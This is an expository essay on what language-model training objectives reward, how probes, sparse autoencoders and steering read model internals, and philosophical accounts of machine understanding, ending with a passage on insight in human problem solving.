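# Defining understanding in machine learning systems and what training objectives reward

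## How language models are trained and how their insides are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People disagree about whether the models understand anything, and both sides appeal to training. Sceptics point out that a model learns only to predict the next word. Their opponents answer that predicting text well may require considerable knowledge of what the text describes. Judging either claim requires knowing what training scores and what researchers can see inside the trained network.

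### The next-token loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word, and the fragments need not follow grammar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of documents. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The network starts from random settings, and at each position in each document the training program looks up the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.

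The resulting score is the next-token loss. For a text of m tokens, x₁ to xₘ, it is

L = −(1/m) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)]

or, in words, the average of minus the log probability of the actual next token given the tokens before it. The general formula for this kind of loss, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out, runs over the whole vocabulary, but every term except the one for the actual token drops out. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

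The sentence "The key opened the door" can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. Nothing comes before the first word, so the model predicts it from a special marker for the start of a document, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| key | 0.01 | 4.61 |
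| opened | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| door | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The terms add up to 11.11 (with natural logarithms), so the loss is 11.11 / 5, or about 2.22. The exponential of the loss, about 9.2, is the perplexity, which means that on average the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about nine equally likely tokens. If more training raises the probability of "door" to 0.90, its term falls to 0.11 and the loss to 2.10. That improvement could come from a tally of how often "door" follows "opened the" or from some internal record of what keys are for, and the loss would be the same either way.

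### What the later stages score

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Any later training that changes it is fine-tuning, and what is scored varies from one kind of fine-tuning to another. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer) in that second batch, but they still call the result a base model. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version therefore requires checking what data the base model was trained on.

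Imitation fine-tuning keeps the next-token score but applies it to different text. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response to imitate. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) gives a formula that scores each response token by the log probability the model assigns it, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. A model gets no credit for favouring an equally good answer that is worded differently. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, many with reasoning traces written by other models.

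Preference tuning scores whole answers by comparing them. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology, and the rejected one advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. Developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives one number to a prompt together with a complete response. If two answers get the numbers r₁ and r₂, the method models the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 as 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the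 reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely than the other.

The raters need not be people, and sometimes there are no raters. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the bigger model does better. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the bigger model's answers had made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of answers over bad ones made it better. This suggests that the choice of what to score matters as much as the choice of text.

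Accuracy-rewarded reinforcement learning also scores a whole answer, but with an automatic check. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The model answers the same question several times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. This one number is used to train all of the answer's thousands of tokens, including the trace. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the group provides no training signal. A trace that considers and resolves an objection gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the result, provided both reach the correct answer.

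The training stages are less distinct than their labels suggest. About 21,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning were general chat, for which another language model graded the response between 0 and 1. Still, the stages had different effects on the model's published scores. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a model as judge, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 69.1 after imitation and 78.6 after preference tuning, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning and to 69.1 when the developers ran that stage for longer. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the same four checkpoints scored 66.2, 70.7, 72.5 and 78.1. AlpacaEval is one of the noisier tests in the set, but its standard deviation between runs is only a little over one point, much smaller than the fall of more than nine points.

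### Objective, learned solution and behaviour

People arguing about what a model "really does" tend to confuse what would lower the loss, what training finds, and what the trained model does.

What would lower the loss depends on the objective and the data, and can be analysed on paper. Training pressure is the extent to which a behaviour or representation lowers the loss or raises the reward, whether or not training ever finds it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the empirical next-token distribution as the share of cases in which each token follows a given context in the training data. A model that reproduced these shares exactly would have the lowest possible loss on that data. Most long passages occur only once, so a model would have to memorise their continuations to reach the lowest loss. Pretraining only gets part of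 the way to this minimum.

Training adjusts a network's settings by gradient descent. The program calculates how small changes to the settings would affect the loss, changes them slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The final settings depend on the architecture and the starting point as well as on the objective, and they can be far from ideal. In principle, a next-token predictor can express any distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. But *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a deliberately simple task on which training failed to find a good predictor, and attributes the failure to the way training supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step.

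*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case of "grokking" in a network that a researcher forgot to stop training before going on holiday. For a long time the network did little except memorise its examples. Then, with the same objective and data, it abruptly began to get unseen cases right, and by several measures it also became simpler inside. Because the same objective is compatible with both states, knowing a model's objective is not enough to determine which state it is in.

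The training objective is again a poor guide to what the trained model does, which has to be learned by observation. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, which does not explain why the first can list pitchers but cannot say how to whisk an egg.

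Pretraining does only reward next-word prediction, but that doesn't settle what the network has learned or what it can do. Once raters or checkers are involved in training, the objective is no longer only next-word prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning gives a model a new function, much as Play-Doh, first sold as wallpaper cleaner, became a toy once its makers began to improve it as one. Their argument doesn't apply to base models, and having the function of giving advice is not enough for understanding the advice. Keller and Eisenmann instead compare training with evolution, where "stay alive" and "reproduce" led to territory and friendship. This shows that simple objectives can have complicated results, but we need evidence about particular models to know whether next-token prediction did.

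It is also a mistake to infer that a model represents some part of the world just because doing so would improve its predictions. Training may have found a simpler heuristic instead, or it may have found no way to improve those predictions.

### Reading a model's insides

Researchers have to examine a trained model to learn what training produced, because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). While a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single entries are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the input or output, such as being about a particular bridge. The further the activations lie along a direction,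 the more strongly the property is present. A network can hold more features than the list has entries if their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features matter at once. Barez and colleagues find evidence that some properties take the form of directions, but also counterexamples to the view that all do. In addition to correspondence, they require that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour. Without that test, finding a feature shows only that the activations vary with a property.

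A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled sentences, saves the activations of one layer, trains the classifier on part of them and tests it on the rest. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe that sorted true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of a small Llama 3 model. They conclude that the model has determined whether a statement is true by its middle layers, but the result shows only that an outside classifier can recover this information, not that the later layers use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists distinguishing causal from merely correlated features as an unsolved problem. Probes also tend to work only in the domain they were trained on, though *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that some carry over to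 other domains surprisingly well.

A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for, but one using a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations of one layer of the model, passes them through a much wider layer of its own, and tries to reconstruct them from the result. A penalty keeps nearly all of the wide layer at or near zero, so each pattern of activations is represented as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most and give it a name. Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. A sparse autoencoder can show that a layer's activations break down into a few directions at a time, many of which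 have a meaning people can read. It is less certain that the model itself computes with these features. Beckmann and Queloz list studies in which the extracted features split, absorbed one another, or reflected statistical accidents.

Steering can show that a direction causally influences a model's output. The researcher adds or subtracts a feature's direction while the model is generating text and watches what changes. When researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering is weaker evidence of what a direction does in normal use, where the network never meets ten times the maximum. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model. A successful test also doesn't show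 that the direction is the only one involved. A model may represent refusal, the example Barez and colleagues discuss, in several places at once.

Even if a probe could read the relevant facts about a subject from a model, and steering them changed the model's answers in the right way, it would still be open whether the model understood the subject, because people disagree about what understanding requires.

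None of the training scores directly measures whether a model reasons from several perspectives. But the next-token loss may favour a model that keeps track of who is speaking and what that person believes, since both affect the next word. A rater may prefer an answer that considers objections or a more confident one, and an accuracy check rewards any reasoning trace that ends in the correct answer. Does this training reward reasoning from several perspectives, and do models learn to do it?

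## Accounts of what it would be for a machine to understand

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One is a look-up table of past observations. The other is an equation from Newtonian physics, d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, the table gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and the equation for 76%, because the equation ignores air resistance and the table records what happened to real objects in air. The example raises the question of which system understands falling better.

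Someone who judges understanding by test scores will choose the table, while someone who cares how the answers are produced will choose the equation, because it captures how distance depends on time and the table only lists results. These two people can agree on every fact about the systems and still disagree, because they mean different things by "understanding". Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, and that people can do this better or worse. Beyond that, Chen and colleagues distinguish two main families of account.

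### Models and abilities

On a model-based account, to understand is to have the right internal representations or algorithms. Unlike the table, the equation explicitly relates time to distance. This difference would remain even if both systems gave the same answers on a test limited to times listed in the table and objects that air barely slows.

The equation is not strictly true of anything that falls through air, and some philosophers hold that understanding has to be accurate. Others point to idealisations such as the frictionless plane, which help scientists understand real slopes. Those who insist on accuracy reply that an idealisation helps only because of what is accurate in it. The equation can be acceptable on either view, since it is right about gravity and its only fault is that it leaves out the air.

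A bigger problem for model-based accounts is that a representation may have no effect on what the system does. If someone regularly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that she understood it, even if a brain scan showed that her brain encoded the law. Defenders of these accounts also have to decide which internal properties matter and find a reliable way to detect them.

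On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do the right range of things, however the system does them. Wittgenstein thought the meaning of a word is often its use, which suggests that a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts. The philosopher James Woodward emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

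An ability theorist can still agree that the equation understands falling better than the table does, because it handles new cases. Suppose the table lists only whole seconds, and someone asks about a fall of 2.5 seconds. The equation gives about 30.6 metres, but the table has no entry for it. A table can be right only about times it contains, so a score of 83% means that at least 83% of the test's questions were already in it.

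A researcher who judges understanding by a system's abilities has to say how far each ability extends. A system that accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, and no finite set of tests settles which. This is one reason researchers who care mainly about abilities still look inside a system.

The two families also treat test results differently. On an ability-based account, performance constitutes understanding, as Chen and colleagues put it, provided it covers the right range of cases. On a model-based account, even perfect performance is only indirect evidence of what is going on inside the system. In practice, researchers who use benchmarks also tend to treat scores as evidence. They take a score on a few hundred reasoning problems as a sign of some more general ability, and rarely claim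 that the benchmark itself is what the system understands.

### Causal history and experience

Some philosophers think that to understand, a machine needs the right history as well as the right models and abilities. Chen and colleagues imagine an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number is connected with strawberries only because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries.

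The requirement makes a difference in their example of an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never talked to her. If the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference has to lie in its history, because its representations and abilities are the same for both.

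The look-up table meets this requirement fairly well if its entries are real measurements, although they connect it to particular falls and not to gravity in general. Training on text written by other models can weaken the connection even as it raises scores.

Others add that some understanding requires experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Perhaps nobody can fully understand a grieving friend without some experience of grief. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker reading, in which understanding love consists of having the right representation of it, though experience may be the only way to acquire that representation. Because there is no accepted way to measure experience, nobody can currently show whether a machine meets the experience requirement. People mostly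 raise the subject either to deny that machines understand or to reject the requirement.

### What "the system" refers to

A claim about understanding also needs a subject. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify it.

| Level | What it includes | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A kind of architecture or learning method, before any training | Do large language models understand language? |
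| Trained system | A particular model with its settings fixed | Does GPT-4 understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with access to tools, the internet or a person's instructions | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? |
| Distributed system | The model and its resources taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, together, understand logic problems? |

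A "base system" in this sense is more general than a base model, which has already been pretrained. One model's failure on a logic problem is weak evidence about the whole architecture, and a correct answer from a model with a search engine may come more from the search engine than from the network. What is being understood needs to be specified just as carefully, since a model could understand English syntax well but have a poor understanding of what English sentences describe.

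### The Chinese Room and Block's machine

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined an English speaker in a room who receives messages in Chinese. The man looks up the characters in a rulebook, follows its instructions and sends back replies that a Chinese speaker outside takes for a native speaker's. The man understands no Chinese. Searle thought the man was doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

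According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system he is part of does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer doesn't settle the matter, because a man who runs a second system in his head may not share whatever understanding it has.

Other critics proposed giving the system cameras and arms, or having the program simulate a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that the man would receive the camera signals as more symbols, and that he could simulate the brain by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes without learning any Chinese. Four decades of debate have produced no consensus.

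Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* argues that the Chinese room example is convincing mainly because of the rulebook. People wrote the rules of AI programs in 1980, and a symbol for "mountain" had no relation to a symbol for "river" unless somebody wrote one in. A neural network learns its parameters from data, and related words end up with related internal representations. The man in the room also can't tell whether a message is about geography or somebody's feelings, while a network's internal states vary with the subject.

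Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle, and Searle's argument can still hold when a neural network replaces the rulebook. A person in the room could do the network's multiplications with pencil and paper and learn nothing about the text. The change does more to help the systems reply, because it is easier to believe that a whole system understands when it contains organised representations of its subject than when it contains a list of instructions.

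In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that is closer to the falling table. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but most people feel that it doesn't understand them.

This is a serious objection to ability-based accounts, because new questions expose the gaps in the falling table, but Block's machine has no gaps within its limit. An ability theorist can say that the limit shows that the machine doesn't understand, or accept that it does. If she says that the answers have to be produced in the right way, she has adopted part of a model-based account.

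No real language model could be Block's machine for text in general, though sceptics often have a similar machine in mind. Beckmann and Queloz describe the view that these models merely tally how often one string of words follows another, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". But Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token passages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those passages are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones to store, so a model has to do something other than look up a stored response when it is given an unfamiliar passage.

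That doesn't show that what models do beyond tallying is understanding, and they may still do a good deal of tallying. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which models recite training text word for word or rely on counts of short word sequences. The important question is how a model produces a particular answer.

### Words without the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It is good at spotting patterns but has never seen anything on the islands. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when the islander meets an angry bear and asks how to defend herself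 with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The octopus story is weak evidence about what today's models can do, because the octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot's training text contains plenty about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller's main claim is that meaning connects words with what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language, and that words alone do not supply this connection. On their view, even if a model trained only on text gave good advice about the bear, it would not understand what the words meant.

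One reply relies on the causal-history requirement. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers extend this chain to language models, which learn from text written by people in the chain. Critics answer that reference also requires sensory contact with the world, or communicative intentions, and that models have neither.

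An older version of the worry is the symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The problem is how a computer's symbols can be about anything if they are connected only to other symbols. Similarly, someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one meaningless string to another. The same problem arises for the lists of numbers inside a neural network.

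Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use a theory of biological function to explain how a state inside a system can represent something. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it. On this theory, an internal state represents the Golden Gate Bridge if it was selected, over the system's history, for doing so. As Beckmann and Queloz explain the argument, training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the internal states that help and changes those that don't. A state that has acquired the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge can then be wrong, for instance by becoming active for the Brooklyn Bridge. This possibility of error is part of what distinguishes a representation from a mere correlation.

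It is less clear what function training gives a state. Pretraining rewards the state for its effect on the next-token loss, so a sceptic can say that its function is to predict words that tend to appear near "Golden Gate Bridge", not to track the bridge itself. The claim that it tracks the bridge is easier to defend when training also uses raters or automatic checks, because they can penalise a sentence for being false as well as for being improbable. Even then, a system may have the function of tracking something without understanding it. A thermostat has the function of tracking temperature but, as Kim remarks, doesn't understand heat.

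### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation. They think much of this debate goes wrong by treating whether language models understand as a yes-or-no question, and they allow that a single model may reach different tiers on different tasks.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which a model has when a single internal feature responds to the many ways a thing can appear. In one cited study, a feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. A feature for a particular bridge has to respond to that bridge in all its forms. It should also reach its highest values only for that bridge, because otherwise it may just be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

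Because responding to the right things shows only a correlation, Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour and help explain its success. Some theories of concepts also require a difference between applying a concept correctly and incorrectly, and on this point Beckmann and Queloz appeal to Mollo and Millière's argument.

The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise, and keeps track of those facts as they change. For example, a model might link its concept of Michael Jordan with its concept of a basketball player. It can then produce the sentence "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because of that link, and not just because the words are likely to occur together.

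Principled understanding is the highest level, in which a model replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. The main evidence for it is that researchers have seen small networks shift suddenly from memorising to generalising. In the example of falling objects, a system would have the concept if it had a feature that represented falling objects however they were described. It would have a fact if it also recorded that a certain stone had fallen 20 metres, and the principle if it computed the distance fallen from the time.

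This is a model-based account that includes a causal test, so it addresses the worry that a model may have representations it doesn't use. It doesn't explain what a model's overall competence consists of. Beckmann and Queloz find that models use many mechanisms in parallel, and that shortcuts survive alongside more principled mechanisms. Someone who relied on a model's grasp of a principle in one conversation might get an answer based on a shortcut in the next.

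### Freeborn's fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets out conditions for understanding that could apply to a person, a network or a colony of bees. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. These predictions must not come from memorisation.

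Freeborn takes his idea of a real regularity from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of it that is shorter than a list of the data and that supports predictions better than chance. In symbols, if D is the data, H a hypothesis about it and L the length of the shortest way to write something down, then H achieves real compression when

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

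The second term is the length of what remains to be written once H is known. A look-up table of a thousand measured distances needs a thousand entries and gets longer with every new observation, so it achieves no compression. With the equation, one writes the formula once and then, for each measurement, a small correction for air resistance.

Compression is necessary on this account but not sufficient, since a network can also compress its data with a misleading shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Freeborn therefore adds a test in which the researcher changes details that should not affect the property, such as the background of a picture, and checks that the predictions stay roughly the same. Understanding is greater when the model is more compact and its predictions hold under more of these changes.

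Freeborn's bridge principles are links that include the steps that turn a situation into numbers for the network and those that turn its output back into a claim. They have to run automatically as part of the system, or a clever user could supply the understanding by interpreting the output. So Freeborn usually attributes understanding to the whole working program rather than to the network alone. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards doesn't count as a bridge principle because it isn't part of the system.

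One of Freeborn's experiments shows how hard this distinction can be to make. He trained a small network, with 4,481 adjustable numbers, on 262,144 points in space near and around a torus (a ring doughnut shape). The network learned to assign each point a value, with zero for points on the surface. A standard program then drew the surface where the network's values were zero. That surface had exactly one hole, although the training made no explicit reference to holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property of the torus. But he describes the drawing program in one place as part of the system and in another as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, then under his own conditions the network has a shape with one hole but no means of deriving that the shape has one.

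Another experiment shows a contrast like the one between the table and the equation. Freeborn trained two versions of a system on observations of Mars by the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. One version fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations but contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. The other assumed, as Kepler did, that planets follow ellipses around the Sun, and had only to find the right ellipse. It estimated the orbit's departure from a circle at 0.096, against a modern value of 0.093, and the Martian year at 687.05 days, which is almost exactly right. It is debatable how much of this success is due to the network, since Freeborn had built in the ellipse.

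He thinks that the curve-fitting version is closer to what networks normally do, and calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A deep learning system often tracks real regularities, but it tends to use many local methods rather than the few general principles a scientist would hope for. Each method may work well in its own area, but a small change to an input that makes no difference to the subject can move the input into another method's area, and the answer may become wrong. The network's internal variables also seldom match the natural variables of the subject.

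Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can fit their data in very many ways, most of them not unified. Training improves a network in small steps, so it often finds a local shortcut before a general rule. Once the shortcut has made the loss low, the objective provides little pressure to replace it. A general rule tends to emerge only when a simple one exists and something else favours simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights.

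The hypothesis explains why a system can impress us on a difficult problem and then fail on an easier one. It also makes the apparent difference between machines and people less sharp. A physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and her knack would probably fail her on the Moon. Freeborn counts such a knack as real but limited understanding. But his experiments concern geometry, astronomy, arithmetic and a board game, and he doesn't claim to have shown that language models understand the world. One would have to ask whether they understand language, and then separately whether that gives them any understanding of what language describes.

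### Why a world model might not be enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use three cases to argue that finding a world model in a system wouldn't establish that the system understands its subject. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They do not say that machines are incapable of understanding.

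The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is a prime number, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and knocks over the first. If the computer finds a divisor, a certain line of dominoes falls, and if it finds none, a different line does. The better explanation for why a particular domino in the "divisor" line never falls is that 641 is prime. A model that tracks every domino provides only the explanation that the domino's neighbours didn't fall either, and so on back to the start.

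Their case from mathematics relies on Henri Poincaré's observation that a person can check every step of a proof without understanding why the steps come in that order. An extreme example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that is one more than a multiple of four is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof uses the three triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) that satisfy x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A special rule pairs off all but one of the triples, which shows that their number is odd. Because it is odd, swapping y and z in each triple must leave at least one unchanged. That triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

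Each step is easy to check, but many mathematicians who can verify the proof feel that they don't understand it. Gupta and Pruthi write that these mathematicians lack, among other things, the ability to pick out the crucial step, explain why anyone would choose those triples, and summarise the strategy.

The last case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. A person can picture the electrons jumping between orbits and still miss the point. Bohr introduced the restriction because heated elements give off light at a few sharp frequencies, which classical physics couldn't explain. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that understanding a theory includes understanding the problem it was meant to solve.

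A defender of world models could reply that these models track the wrong things, and that a better one would represent the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can be added to a world model, the theory can never fail, and that its defender has put the understanding into the model by hand. This is a fair criticism of people who would call any internal representation a world model, but it is less persuasive about a given network. Whether the network represents primality and uses it to predict the dominoes is a factual question, and the answer may be no.

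The domino case mainly shows that a model has to represent its subject at the right level. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, since their highest tier requires a principle that unifies the facts. The proof case is harder for model-based accounts to accommodate, because Gupta and Pruthi find a set of abilities missing there, and it isn't obvious which internal representation would amount to having them.

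*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) raises a related doubt from neuroscience. The human brain has a network of regions, mostly on the left side, that responds to language and not to arithmetic, music or reasoning. It responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Severe damage to it can leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. Casto and colleagues conclude that this network produces only a shallow understanding, based on patterns in how people use words.

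Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding requires the brain's language network to pass what it has extracted to other regions, which build models of people's minds, of physical objects and of places. The evidence is strongest for minds. A region above and behind the right ear becomes active when people read about what a character believes, even if nobody asks them about it, and it also responds to silent films that call for the same kind of thinking. There is much less evidence for most other regions. Casto and colleagues also acknowledge that activity in the relevant region doesn't guarantee understanding, because a reader may try to picture a scene and fail.

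They compare the language network with early language models such as GPT-2 (2019), which wrote fluent sentences but were poor at using language to get things done. The comparison doesn't rule out deep understanding in later models. Developers can connect a model to systems for vision or physics, and there is some evidence that models trained only on text form separate internal specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking. If so, the language part of a single network could pass information to its other parts. Under the proposal, fluent language is not a sign that information has been passed on in this way.

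### What would count as evidence

Each account makes different findings relevant, and a result that is decisive on one may be beside the point on another.

| Account or requirement | What would support a claim of understanding | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A representation that matches the structure of the subject and that the system uses | A high score with no information about how the system got it |
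| Ability-based | Success over the right range of tasks, including new cases and "what if" questions | Success only on questions close to the training data |
| Causal history | Training or interaction that connects the system with the thing in question | The same internal state with no such connection |
| Experience | Signs that the system has the relevant experience, if anyone finds a way to detect them | Fluent talk about feelings |
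| Three tiers | A feature specific to one thing, links between features that encode facts, or a compact mechanism behind many facts, each with a causal role | A feature that only correlates with its subject |
| Fractured understanding | Predictions that survive irrelevant changes and come from a model more compact than the data | A probe's success at reading information that the system doesn't use |
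| Passing content beyond language | Use of components that model minds, objects or places and also work without language | Grammatical and coherent text |

Gupta and Pruthi decline to define understanding, and their case studies don't yield a general test for it. They would look for the ability to explain and summarise a proof, and to connect a physical theory with the problem it addresses. A language model may have been trained on many summaries of a famous proof, so a good summary would be better evidence of understanding if the proof were new.

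The same caution applies to tests designed for people. When a law student does well on the bar exam, examiners infer that she understands the law, and they can usually assume that she has studied cases and can apply what she learned to new ones. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored highly on the exam without any legal experience, and that its score may not reflect the ability to generalise that such a score indicates in a student. The inference from score to understanding therefore has to be checked again for the model, even if its answers are as good as a student's.

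## What would count as insight and as reasoning from several perspectives

Psychologists use "insight" to mean that a solver restructures a problem, coming to see it differently, and can then find a solution they couldn't find before. Readers of reasoning traces tend to use the word more broadly. They apply it when a model changes course with a phrase such as "Wait, let's reconsider" and then reaches the right answer, as sometimes happens.

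### Insight in people

In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched captive chimpanzees on Tenerife try to get food they could not reach. Some stacked boxes and climbed up, and one, called Sultan, used two sticks together as one long stick. Köhler thought they succeeded because they had come to see the boxes as something to stand on, rather than by trying things at random until one worked.

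Karl Duncker, who trained with Köhler's circle in Berlin, studied the same thing in people. He asked them to fix candles to a door using a set of objects that included tacks and small boxes. The solution is to tack a box to the door as a shelf. People found this harder when the boxes had things in them, apparently because they then saw a box only as a container.

Stellan Ohlsson later turned the idea into representational change theory. As *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* explains, the theory builds on an older one in which solving a problem means searching through the possible moves. The search cannot succeed if the person's representation of the problem leaves out the right move. This can happen because perception groups the parts of the problem into chunks, or because prior knowledge adds restrictions that the problem doesn't contain.

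Matchstick puzzles, in which the solver moves one stick to make an equation true, illustrate both causes. In XI = III + III, most people see the X as a single thing, but it consists of two sticks, and moving one turns it into a V, which gives VI = III + III. In III = III + III, people tend to assume that only the numerals can change. The solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign by moving its vertical stick, which gives III = III = III.

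Someone who makes the wrong assumption gets stuck, and in Ohlsson's theory this impasse has to come before the insight. *Intuition and Insight* points out that experience can therefore make a problem harder. In a 1942 experiment, people who had solved a series of water-jar problems by one method kept using it on later problems that had a simpler solution. *Activity-Based Approach to the Teaching and Psychology of Insightful Problem Solving* credits Ohlsson and his colleague Günther Knoblich with distinguishing between getting past the impasse and solving the problem. For example, a person who realises that the plus sign can change still has to work out where to put the stick.

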